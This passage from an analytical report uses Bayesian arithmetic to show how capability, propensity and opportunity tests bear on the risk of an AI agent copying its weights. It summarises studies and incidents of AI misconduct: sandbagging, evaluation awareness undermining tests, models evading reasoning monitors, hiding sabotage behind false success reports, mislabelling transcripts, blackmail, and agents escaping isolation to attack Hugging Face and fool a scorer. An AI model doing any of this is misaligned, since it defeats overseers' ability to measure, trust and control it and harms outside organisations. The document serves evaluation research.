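| yes | no | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.0450 | 8.3% |
| no | yes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 8.7% |
| no | no | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 | 78.4% |

The low score lowers the probability of capability from 50% to 12.8% and raises the probability of propensity from 10% to 13.3%. The probability that the agent has both falls only from 5.0% to 4.6%. An evaluator who multiplied the two separate figures would get 1.7%, too low by a factor of 2.7. If opportunity has a probability of 40% and is independent of the rest, the probability of danger falls from 2.0% to 1.8%, whereas multiplying the three separate figures would give 0.7%.

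A low score barely changes the joint probability because agents with both the capability and the propensity score low 50% of the time, close to the 54.5% average for all agents. Among capable agents, the probability of the propensity rises from 10% before the test to 36% after a low score, because the low score excludes the harmless agents that scored high. Most of the capable agents that score low are still harmless ones that underperformed by chance.

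A high score on the same test raises the probability of capability to 94.5%, lowers the probability of propensity to 6.0%, and raises the probability of both to 5.5%. The probability of both is therefore between 4.6% and 5.5% whatever the result. The test gives strong evidence about whether the agent is capable, but almost none about whether it is both capable and prone to harm.

### Studies of sandbagging

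The 0.5 in the example concerns sandbagging, which researchers have begun to study. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, credit van der Weij and colleagues with first defining it as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. In 2024, van der Weij's group showed that instructions or extra training could make language models do badly on chosen capability tests while keeping their general performance. Later that year, another group found models underperforming without being instructed to. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so to be helpful, a goal it had acquired in training.

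Deliberate failure is therefore not always a sign of harmful propensity. If harmless capable agents in the example scored low 30% of the time instead of 10%, a low score would leave a 25% probability of capability, and the probability of both capability and harmful propensity would fall to 3.9%. The score would be weaker evidence against capability and also weaker evidence about propensity.

Tice and colleagues looked for sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise should lower an ordinary model's score, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting the underperformance before it damages the underlying skill. They divided each model's best score under noise by its score without noise. On one set of school science questions, a mid-sized model's ratio was 1.03 when it was trying and 10.3 when researchers had told it to do badly. The gap was often smaller. Another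 model's ratio on a test of hazardous knowledge was 1.07 when it was trying and 1.18 when it was sandbagging. A classifier using this ratio separated sandbagging from ordinary models with 96.2% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

If the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of model, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.962/0.038, or 25. In the running example, capable agents score low by accident 10% of the time, and those that are also harm-prone score low deliberately another 40% of the time. After a low score, the chance that the failure was deliberate is 3.7%, and a positive result raises it to 49%. A negative result is more useful, since it lowers the probability that the agent is both capable and harm-prone from 4.6% to 1.1%. These figures hold only if the classifier works as well on an agent with its own reasons to fail as it does on models that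 researchers made to underperform.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examined a small model, Llama-3-8B, which researchers told to do badly on multiple-choice questions. Its answers clustered on particular positions, with 31.8% on option E and 26.1% on option F, a pattern that an examiner could spot. However, a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers, according to the paper.

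*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to rule out lack of ability as the cause of a low score. Researchers gave a model a harmless test, presented as a stand-in for a dangerous one, and counted only questions it had already answered correctly in a plain version. Because they instructed the model to hide its ability, the experiment shows how a model behaves when someone gives it the motive, but not how often a model would develop that motive itself.

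The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied whether auditors could catch sandbagging without knowing where to look. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

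In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and inspect their internal workings, but not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It gave each harmless model a probability above 90% of sandbagging, and named one of the two real sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. One of the models it suspected was a copy of the organisers' small trusted reference model, made to look larger by adding layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of that size to score better, so it took the mediocre scores for concealment. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team may have overstated its probabilities.

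In the second phase the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It trained them on one correct demonstration of a task and tested them again. This fully restored the hidden performance of one sandbagger, and the blue team changed its verdict on that model. The team ran out of time to try the method on the computer-hacking task where the second sandbagger was underperforming, and it ended the game with two of five models classified correctly. A later check showed that one demonstration would have raised the second sandbagger's score on that task by about 35 percentage points.

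The training sometimes raised harmless models' scores too, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions. A jump in score therefore shows that the model has the capability, but is weaker evidence that the model had been hiding it. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the study, notes that training can remove sandbagging even when nobody can tell whether there was any. AISI still wants better detection, because sandbagging could point to other deceptive behaviour.

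### How better testing changes the 0.5

The example makes sandbagging too easy if evaluators can prevent it or make it rare. In that case, the chance that a capable, harm-prone agent scores low falls from 0.5 towards the 0.1 of a harmless capable agent. The table shows the effect of changing only this chance, with the same invented priors in every row.

| Chance of a low score with both conditions | Capability after a low score | Propensity | Both | Danger |
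|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no sandbagging) | 9.5% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 10.4% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 12.8% | 13.3% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 15.2% | 15.6% | 7.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.95 (perfect imitation of an incapable agent) | 16.3% | 16.7% | 8.4% | 3.3% |

In the first row, the score depends only on capability, so multiplying the separate probabilities gives the exact probability of both conditions. From the first row to the last, the probability of capability less than doubles, but the probability of both conditions rises almost ninefold. At values above about 0.55, a low score raises the probability that the agent has both.

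How far the 0.5 should fall depends on the evidence that training works. In the main game, one demonstration would have restored the abilities of both sandbaggers. Given two successes in two trials, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record, gives a 75% chance that the method works on the next such model. With training, the 0.5 becomes 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2, and a low score leaves a 1.9% probability of both conditions. If the training also taught the task to a few incapable agents, so that they scored low 90% of the time instead of 95%, that probability would rise only to 2.0%.

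But 75% may be too high for an agent with its own goals. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform on cue may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of emergent goals or their own reasoning. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same original model. AISI adds that good demonstrations are hard to produce for open-ended tasks, and that outside testers often lack the access they need to train a model.

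Balesni and colleagues add that the demonstrations must come from a source at least as capable as the model and must teach a method that suits it. If a model is best at solving physics problems by simulation, training it on algebraic solutions could lower its score. The model must also be unable to resist the training. In tasks with many steps, the model's own actions may lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover, and it is an open question whether an advanced model could then go back to sandbagging.

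Anthropic makes the same argument about Opus 4.6. The model had trained on mathematics and software tasks like those in the capability tests, so Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the model could sandbag them. Anthropic says sandbagging is harder to rule out on sabotage tests, and there it relies on its general reasons for thinking the model has no dangerous goals. The low score on those tests is therefore only as reassuring as the evidence on propensity.

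Evaluators can also monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to fail. This works as long as the model has to plan in readable text. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, could underperform on evaluations without detection, and that it was less likely than the previous model to write down incriminating reasoning. This doesn't show that the model tends to underperform deliberately, but monitoring can no longer justify a large cut in the 0.5 for such a model. Evaluators also can't always argue that a model is too limited to sandbag. Balesni and colleagues point out that this argument is circular when the test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires.

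Results from earlier models provide another check. Capabilities usually grow with the scale of training, so Balesni and colleagues recommend testing at regular intervals and investigating if a larger model does worse than the trend predicts. Suppose the agent's predecessors in the example all had the skill, so the evaluator puts the probability of capability at 90% before the test. With the 0.5 unchanged, a low score lowers that probability to 57% but raises the probability that the agent has both the capability and the propensity from 9% to 20%.

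## Propensity tests as evidence

An evaluator can test capability by ordering the agent to copy the weights, but to test propensity she has to leave the choice to the agent. She gives it ordinary work in a replica of the company's systems, puts the weights and a route out within its reach, and records whether it copies them. The result depends on the agent's propensity, but also on the situation she stages and whether the agent believes it is real.

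### A tendency that varies with the situation

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as a model's systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours. A systematic tendency need not be constant. To use invented numbers, an agent might copy its weights on 0.1% of ordinary tasks, but on 5% of tasks in which it has read that the company plans to replace it. If that news comes up in 2% of its tasks, it copies its weights on about 0.2% of tasks overall, and the chance of at least one copy over 1,000 tasks is 86%.

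Evaluators stage pressure because a small test of everyday tasks would probably miss the copying. At these rates, 50 tasks drawn from everyday use would show no copying 91% of the time, whereas 50 tasks with the news about replacement would produce at least one copy 92% of the time. But the rate in the staged tasks is 25 times the rate in use, so the evaluator has to know how often the company's real work resembles the staged situation. She also needs a cut-off rate, because P either holds or fails. She could say that the agent has the propensity if it would more likely than not copy its weights at least once in the 1,000 tasks the company has planned, which means a rate above about 0.07% per task.

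### Tendencies that can be too weak or too strong

Exam designers use item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a question. With θ for ability, b for difficulty and a for how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones, a standard version is

Pr(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

More ability always helps in this formula. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that propensities work differently, because a task can require neither too little nor too much of a tendency. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payoff, at $15, but a reckless model takes the third and an overcautious one takes the first. Their formula therefore has a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

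Pr(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the band. At either limit the probability is about one half. If u is infinite, the last factor equals 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

The tendency to copy weights also has an acceptable range. An agent that is too reluctant to copy files will fail to make the company's own backups, and one that is too willing will make copies nobody asked for. Only exceeding the upper limit is dangerous, but training the tendency as low as possible would make the agent bad at legitimate work.

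To test the model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. For each, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency and not a lack of skill. They then gave 12 language models instructions that pushed each tendency to one of seven levels. For most language models and tendencies, the level estimated from the answers had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level. A measured propensity therefore holds only for the instructions the language model had at the time.

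They also checked whether propensities help to predict success on six existing benchmarks not designed to measure them. Adding propensities to capabilities raised the AUROC by 0.019 on a benchmark left out of the training data. (AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong.) On benchmarks the predictor had trained on, the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero. So measuring both capability and propensity gives a small advantage, at least for mild tendencies and exam-style questions. The researchers expect propensity to matter more in long agent tasks, but they did not test this.

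### Which features of a situation change behaviour

In *Propensity Inference*, a study from AISI, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) looked for the features of a situation that lead models to misbehave. They built 11 simulated work settings in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. They varied 12 features independently. Six were strategic, such as whether the model's goal conflicted with people's goals, whether the model faced replacement, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included instructions to act independently, irrelevant background material and the date. The study covered 23 models and 628,653 runs.

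Järviniemi and colleagues measure changes in the odds of misbehaviour instead of its absolute rate. If a model resists shutdown in a scenario that researchers built to produce resistance, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a way to manipulate it into resisting, as they could with any behaviour. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else the same helps to separate these explanations.

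Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the misbehaviour. Giving a model a goal, or a goal that conflicted with people's, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Whether the misbehaviour would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not acting for the sake of the outcome. The researchers add that the models may have missed the cues about whether it would work, which were subtler than the goal conflicts.

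At first they typically saw no misbehaviour, so they altered the scenes until some appeared. This risks what they call circular analysis. If a researcher adjusts a scene containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because part of the first result was luck. To avoid this, they judged each alteration on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They think this protects their comparisons, but they are unsure whether the results apply to more natural situations.

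An evaluator can therefore rely more safely on such a study for the size of an effect than for the rate of a behavior. If she knew that her agent copies its weights on 0.1% of ordinary tasks, and a goal conflict tripled the odds (both figures are invented), she could estimate a rate of 0.3% for tasks with a conflict. Without the ordinary rate, she couldn't turn the multiplier into a probability.

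### Perceived opportunity

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, sort test scenarios by the fraud triangle, a theory from criminology that is related to the triad. It holds that people commit fraud when they feel pressure, see an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. The benchmark has 35 workplace scenarios, one for each pairing of seven industries with five threats to the agent's goals, and its developers ran 10 models 25 times on each. In one scenario, an office assistant learns that its trial will end on 8 May and that a particular administrator can extend it. The scenario tests whether the assistant does its assigned work or tries to influence her. The researchers then removed the threat, the opportunity, or both. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of five models misbehaved.

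| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In these scenarios, opportunity means an opening that the agent can notice, whereas condition O concerns the access the company actually gives it. The results still matter for the joint probability, because the chain rule uses the propensity of agents that have an open route. When a threat was present, adding an opening multiplied GPT-5.4's rate by more than five and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 1.8, so an evaluator who tests agents without an open route will probably underestimate that propensity.

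Within the GPT-5.4 family, the smaller models misbehaved more. Thorstad's argument about capable systems would predict this, but larger models would also appear to behave better if they were quicker to recognise a test.

### From a rate to a likelihood ratio

Suppose the evaluator's agent copies its weights in 6 of 20 runs of one staged scene. If agents with the tendency copy 30% of the time in this scene and agents without it copy 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is (0.30/0.05)⁶ × (0.70/0.95)¹⁴, or about 650. That would raise the probability that the agent has the tendency from 10% to 98.6%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the evaluator knows how behaviour in the scene relates to behaviour in use.

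Her main doubt is about how the rate in this scene relates to the tendency. Suppose 70% of agents with the tendency would show a rate near 30% here, but so would 15% of agents without it, because the scene pushes them into the act. The likelihood ratio is then 4.7, and the probability of propensity rises only to 34%. Running the same scene 2,000 more times would barely change that probability. She would learn more from a few runs of a scene that works differently.

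The way evaluators find their scenarios also weakens the evidence. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of case studies that Anthropic published, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for failures. They wrote simulated deployments, adjusted them and then usually ran each finished scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, the model works for a research team that has overruled its objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one transcript, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported a routine success. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs combined.

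Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario largely against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. The samples are also small, so a model with no hidden sabotage in 20 runs could have a true rate as high as 16%, at the 95% confidence level.

Searching many scenes for misbehaviour can weaken the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent without the tendency misbehaves in 5% of the scenes an evaluator might write, and an agent with it in 30%. Misbehaviour in one scene chosen in advance has a likelihood ratio of 6. If she instead writes 30 scenes and reports only that at least one produced misbehaviour, she would get that result 79% of the time even if the agent lacked the tendency, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. She can recover most of the information by reporting how many scenes produced misbehaviour, since she should expect about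 nine if the agent has the tendency and one or two if it doesn't.

### Mistakes and harmful requests

An agent may do the harmful act in a test because of a different tendency from the one the evaluator wants to measure. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, a company founder asks an agent to tidy records that show a suspicious payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Such a rate estimates how likely a model is to comply when someone attempts misuse, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent would copy its own weights unasked. GPT-5.5 also refused to send a misleading notice in one run, and in another it leaked the founder's files to warn the investors. A single pass rate would hide these differences.

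Harm can also come from misunderstanding. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent inside OpenAI that switched off security alerts because it thought they were covered by a user's order to send no messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. This was a harmful tendency in the sense used here. Clearer instructions might fix it, but they would not fix a tendency to escape monitoring. An assessor who treated the two alike would therefore predict the wrong behaviour in other situations.

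To test whether models mislabelled transcripts by mistake or on purpose, Lynch and colleagues changed only what the prompt said the labels would be used for. In each transcript, another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said trainers would use this label to discourage such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt said they would use the "compliant" label to discourage refusals instead, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so carelessness cannot explain the difference.

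Researchers often use language models to judge propensity tests, so this finding also affects the measurements. A judge model that shares the tested model's objections might mark a bad run as clean. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge model with a human expert on 105 responses and found substantial agreement, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's errors included mistaking neutral phrases for malicious ones.

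A model's written reasoning gives another clue to its motives. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of Zhang and colleagues' full scenarios, but only 30% of its responses showed that it had noticed the threat and the opening, recognised that using the opening would be wrong, and given a reason for its choice. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore reflect poor understanding, which a more capable model would not share. This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning does not always match what caused its action.

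### Evaluation awareness

Everything so far assumes that the agent treats the scene as real. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias the result in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because of the test, or behave badly because it sees that its simulated actions have no consequences.

The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to count how often it mentions this in its reasoning. Infobae describes a study of six models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, in which the models voiced awareness in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, while no model from outside Google did so more than twice.

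Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on internal activations could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 (0.5 is guessing). Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment that suppressed the internal representations of awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

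Models are also becoming more aware that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to near the level of US models within a few months. Making the test scenarios less dramatic may not help much. Järviniemi and colleagues expected a conflict between the model's goals and people's to reveal a test, but it at most doubled the odds that Claude 4.5 models voiced awareness.

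### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the evaluator stages a scene and the agent leaves the weights alone. Let s be the probability that an agent with the tendency recognises the test, g the probability that it behaves well if it does, and h the probability that it behaves well if it does not. Then

Pr(clean | P) = s × g + (1 − s) × h

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with the tendency gives a clean result 95% of the time when it recognises the test (g = 0.95) and 30% of the time when it doesn't (h = 0.3). If a less capable model recognises the test 10% of the time, its chance of a clean result is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.365. If a more capable model recognises it 80% of the time, its chance is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82. An agent without the tendency gives a clean result 98% of the time, whatever its capability, and fails the other 2% by mistake.

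The likelihood ratio of a clean result for the propensity is 0.365/0.98 = 0.37 for the less capable model and 0.82/0.98 = 0.84 for the capable one. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence against the propensity in the capable model, and only a capable agent can be dangerous. The next table applies these ratios to the running example, in which the prior probabilities are 50% for capability and 10% for propensity, and the two are independent before the test.

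| Capability | Propensity | Prior | Chance of a clean result | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.05 | 0.82 | 4.4% |
| yes | no | 0.45 | 0.98 | 46.9% |
| no | yes | 0.05 | 0.365 | 1.9% |
| no | no | 0.45 | 0.98 | 46.9% |

The probability of propensity falls from 10% to 6.3%, but most of the fall comes from incapable agents, among whom it drops to 4.0%. Among capable agents it drops only to 8.5%. The probability that the agent has both capability and propensity therefore falls only from 5.0% to 4.4%, and the probability of danger from 2.0% to 1.7%. Multiplying the separate probabilities would give a 1.3% probability of danger. Applying the ratio of 0.37 to every agent would give 0.8%, less than half the correct figure.

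Misbehaviour in a propensity test is also weaker evidence when the agent is more capable. The likelihood ratio is 0.18/0.02 = 9 for the more capable agent, compared with 32 for the less capable one.

Repeating the test helps much more if the agent recognises each scene independently. For the capable agent, ten clean results then have a combined ratio of 0.17. If the scenes share a telltale feature, so that the agent recognises either all of them or none, the combined ratio is 0.59, about the same as for three independent clean results. The evaluator therefore gains more from varying the scenes than from adding similar ones.

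### How far awareness spoils the tests

People disagree about the size of s and the gap between g and h. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described a model that identified a scenario as a "Redwood task", after an AI safety research group. He thought this awareness came mostly from alignment training in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from capability training in an earlier experimental model. If he is right, changing only one part of training will not remove evaluation awareness.

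A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that voiced awareness has little effect on behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In the running example, if g were as low as h, a clean result would have a ratio of 0.31 however often the agent recognised the test. The sabotage scenario fits this view, though weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced awareness and in 4 of the other 8.

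One experiment suggests that a model's response to being told it is in a test can change between releases. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. On a more ordinary task, Fable 5.2 still exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did. peralice calls the work very tentative. It used only one environment, and its explicit statement is a stronger cue than most tests give. But it shows that evidence about g and h from one model may not carry over to its successor.

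Developers accept that models' awareness of being tested affects the results, and OpenAI has written that it has already influenced alignment evaluations. The company says in *How we measure alignment* that the tests are still useful. Hsu and Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in real programming work. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose help explain the gap. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed that the test was about warnings, and in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use.

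This is good evidence that a test can rank models. Calculating a joint probability requires an absolute rate, though, and the test can't provide one unless the evaluator knows how often some reference model misbehaves in real use. OpenAI could measure that for warnings, which come up often in programming, but nobody can do the same for an agent that copies its weights.

The study also describes a problem that the running example leaves out: the test itself may cause harmless agents to misbehave. Suppose capable agents without the tendency also recognise the test 80% of the time, and in 20% of those cases they copy the weights because they think it is a game. They then misbehave 16.4% of the time, compared with 18% for capable agents with the tendency. The likelihood ratio is 1.1 for a bad result and 0.98 for a clean one, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether a capable agent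 has the tendency.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to make tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes scenarios that Anthropic builds from real internal transcripts. In the running example, if the capable agent recognized tests 40% of the time instead of 80%, the likelihood ratio of a clean result would fall from 0.84 to 0.57, and the probability of danger afterwards from 1.7% to 1.2%. Such gains may not last, because a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar results on most alignment tests. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, interprets the similar scores as a step backwards. That follows if recognizing a test makes models behave better, because the same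 clean score is then weaker evidence, but Hsu and Arnesen's results show that it can also make them behave worse.

According to Business Standard, Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and it intends to keep parallel arguments for safety. These arguments help to the extent that they don't depend on how the model behaves when it knows it is being observed.

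Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested avoids the need for a convincing scene. If this worked perfectly in the example, a clean result would have a ratio of 0.31 even for a capable agent, and the probability of danger would fall to 0.7%. But participants in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* disagree about whether the changed behaviour reveals the model's real propensity or only a loss of intelligence caused by the intervention. One participant proposes comparing the effect with that of random interventions that reduce performance equally. Another points out that Anthropic did not rerun all its alignment tests with awareness suppressed.

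## Opportunity, incidents and clean records

An evaluator has to infer capability and propensity from what a model does. Opportunity depends mostly on what the company has set up around the model, so she can learn a lot about it by reading the agent's permissions and testing its connections. Opportunity can also change much faster, because an engineer can open a route by editing one network setting, while changing what a model can do or tends to do usually takes more training or new instructions.

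### What an evaluator can inspect

In the running example, the evaluator inspects the agent's access, tools, permissions and scale of use. Access covers the data and networks the agent's machine can reach, such as the storage that holds the weights and any connection to the internet. Tools are the programs it can run, such as one that transfers files. Permissions determine what its account may do, such as whether it may read the weights or only the code. Scale of use is how many copies of the agent run, for how long, and whether they can communicate. She also inspects safeguards such as monitoring and approval steps, which make an attempt less likely to succeed.

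Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspection overlooks an open route 10% of the time and correctly finds nothing 98% of the time when every route is closed. If the evaluator finds no open route, the likelihood ratio for opportunity is 0.1/0.98, or about 0.10. The probability of opportunity falls from 40% to 6.4%, and the probability of danger falls from 2% to 0.32%, compared with 1.7% after the clean propensity test in the previous section.

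But an inspection goes out of date. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone's change opens a route and leaves it open, there is a 26% chance that this will happen within 30 days. The probability of opportunity is then back up to 31% and the probability of danger to 1.5%, although the model hasn't changed. This is a reason to assess companies at regular intervals, not just once per model. METR designed its frontier risk report that way, and tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026, whether or not the companies release new models.

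A setup mistake that is unlikely in any one session is likely to happen at least once over thousands, and a mistake in a shared template creates an opportunity for harm in every session that uses it.

### Failed and successful attempts

An incident is evidence of capability, propensity and opportunity, because the harm cannot happen unless the agent has the skill, acts, and is not blocked, although an agent without the propensity might do the harm once by mistake. A failed attempt is also evidence of propensity, but it counts against capability or opportunity.

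Suppose an agent with the tendency has a 50% chance of trying to copy its weights over a month, and an agent without it has a 1% chance of doing so by mistake. An attempt succeeds 90% of the time if the agent has both the capability and the opportunity, and never otherwise. The table applies these invented figures to the original priors.

| | Before | After a failed attempt | After a successful attempt |
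|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 50% | 39% | 100% |
| Propensity | 10% | 85% | 85% |
| Opportunity | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| Danger | 2.0% | 2.1% | 85% |

The probability of propensity is the same in the last two columns because the agent's tendency affects whether it tries, not whether it succeeds. The failed attempt barely changes the probability of danger, because it makes propensity more likely and success less likely, and the two effects nearly cancel. A company that looked only at that figure would miss why the attempt matters. If it replaced the agent with a successor that was certain to be capable, and propensity and opportunity stayed the same, the probability of danger would be 23%, compared with 4% without the failed attempt.

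The logs of a failed attempt may show which condition was missing. If the agent gathered the files intact and a closed network stopped the transfer, the failure is evidence that the agent had the capability but lacked the opportunity.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They were running under reduced safeguards, and an internal research model carried out most of the break-in.

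The incident showed that the agents were capable of the attack as a group. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A capability test of one agent alone would therefore have understated what the group could do.

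The agents also had opportunity, though OpenAI had intended to give them none. Some of this apparent opportunity was the agents' own doing, because skill at getting around a safeguard counts as capability. They also relied on weaknesses in other organisations' systems, which OpenAI could not have inspected. An evaluator who had checked only the intended setup would have concluded that the agents had no opportunity.

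Propensity was harder to judge. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, METR read agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, with the help of AI tools, and found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had been given impossible tasks, which the test's developers had included by mistake. Neither account suggests the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face, but METR's is better evidence that they knew they were breaking the rules.

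The share of agents that showed the tendency depends on which agents one counts. Of the 533 that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent of them took part. The first figure is relevant to an agent that sees its peers attacking, while the second includes many agents that never found the board. The 700 participants read the same messages, so they are not independent evidence of propensity. Greenblatt (2026) estimates, in his own summary of the investigation under the same title, that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, so most of the evidence concerns the internal model.

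METR's investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how the tendency arose in training. METR also could not run the internal model, so it could not test whether changing the situation would change the behaviour.

Anthropic (2026) provides some evidence about where such a tendency could come from. Its researchers simulated a simplified version of the attack and made the technical steps easy, so that the result would depend on willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production Claude models they tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in settings that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that training can create the tendency, but it does not establish that OpenAI's model acquired it that way.

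### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic also investigated four incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The incidents involved seven runs by four models, all in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. This error, which an inspection could have found, created the opportunity. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked.

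The incidents also showed that the models had the skill to break into real systems, at least without the protections that Anthropic adds to its released models. What they showed about propensity remained in dispute. On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. After further study, it changed its view and now thinks that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks and reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the systems were real.

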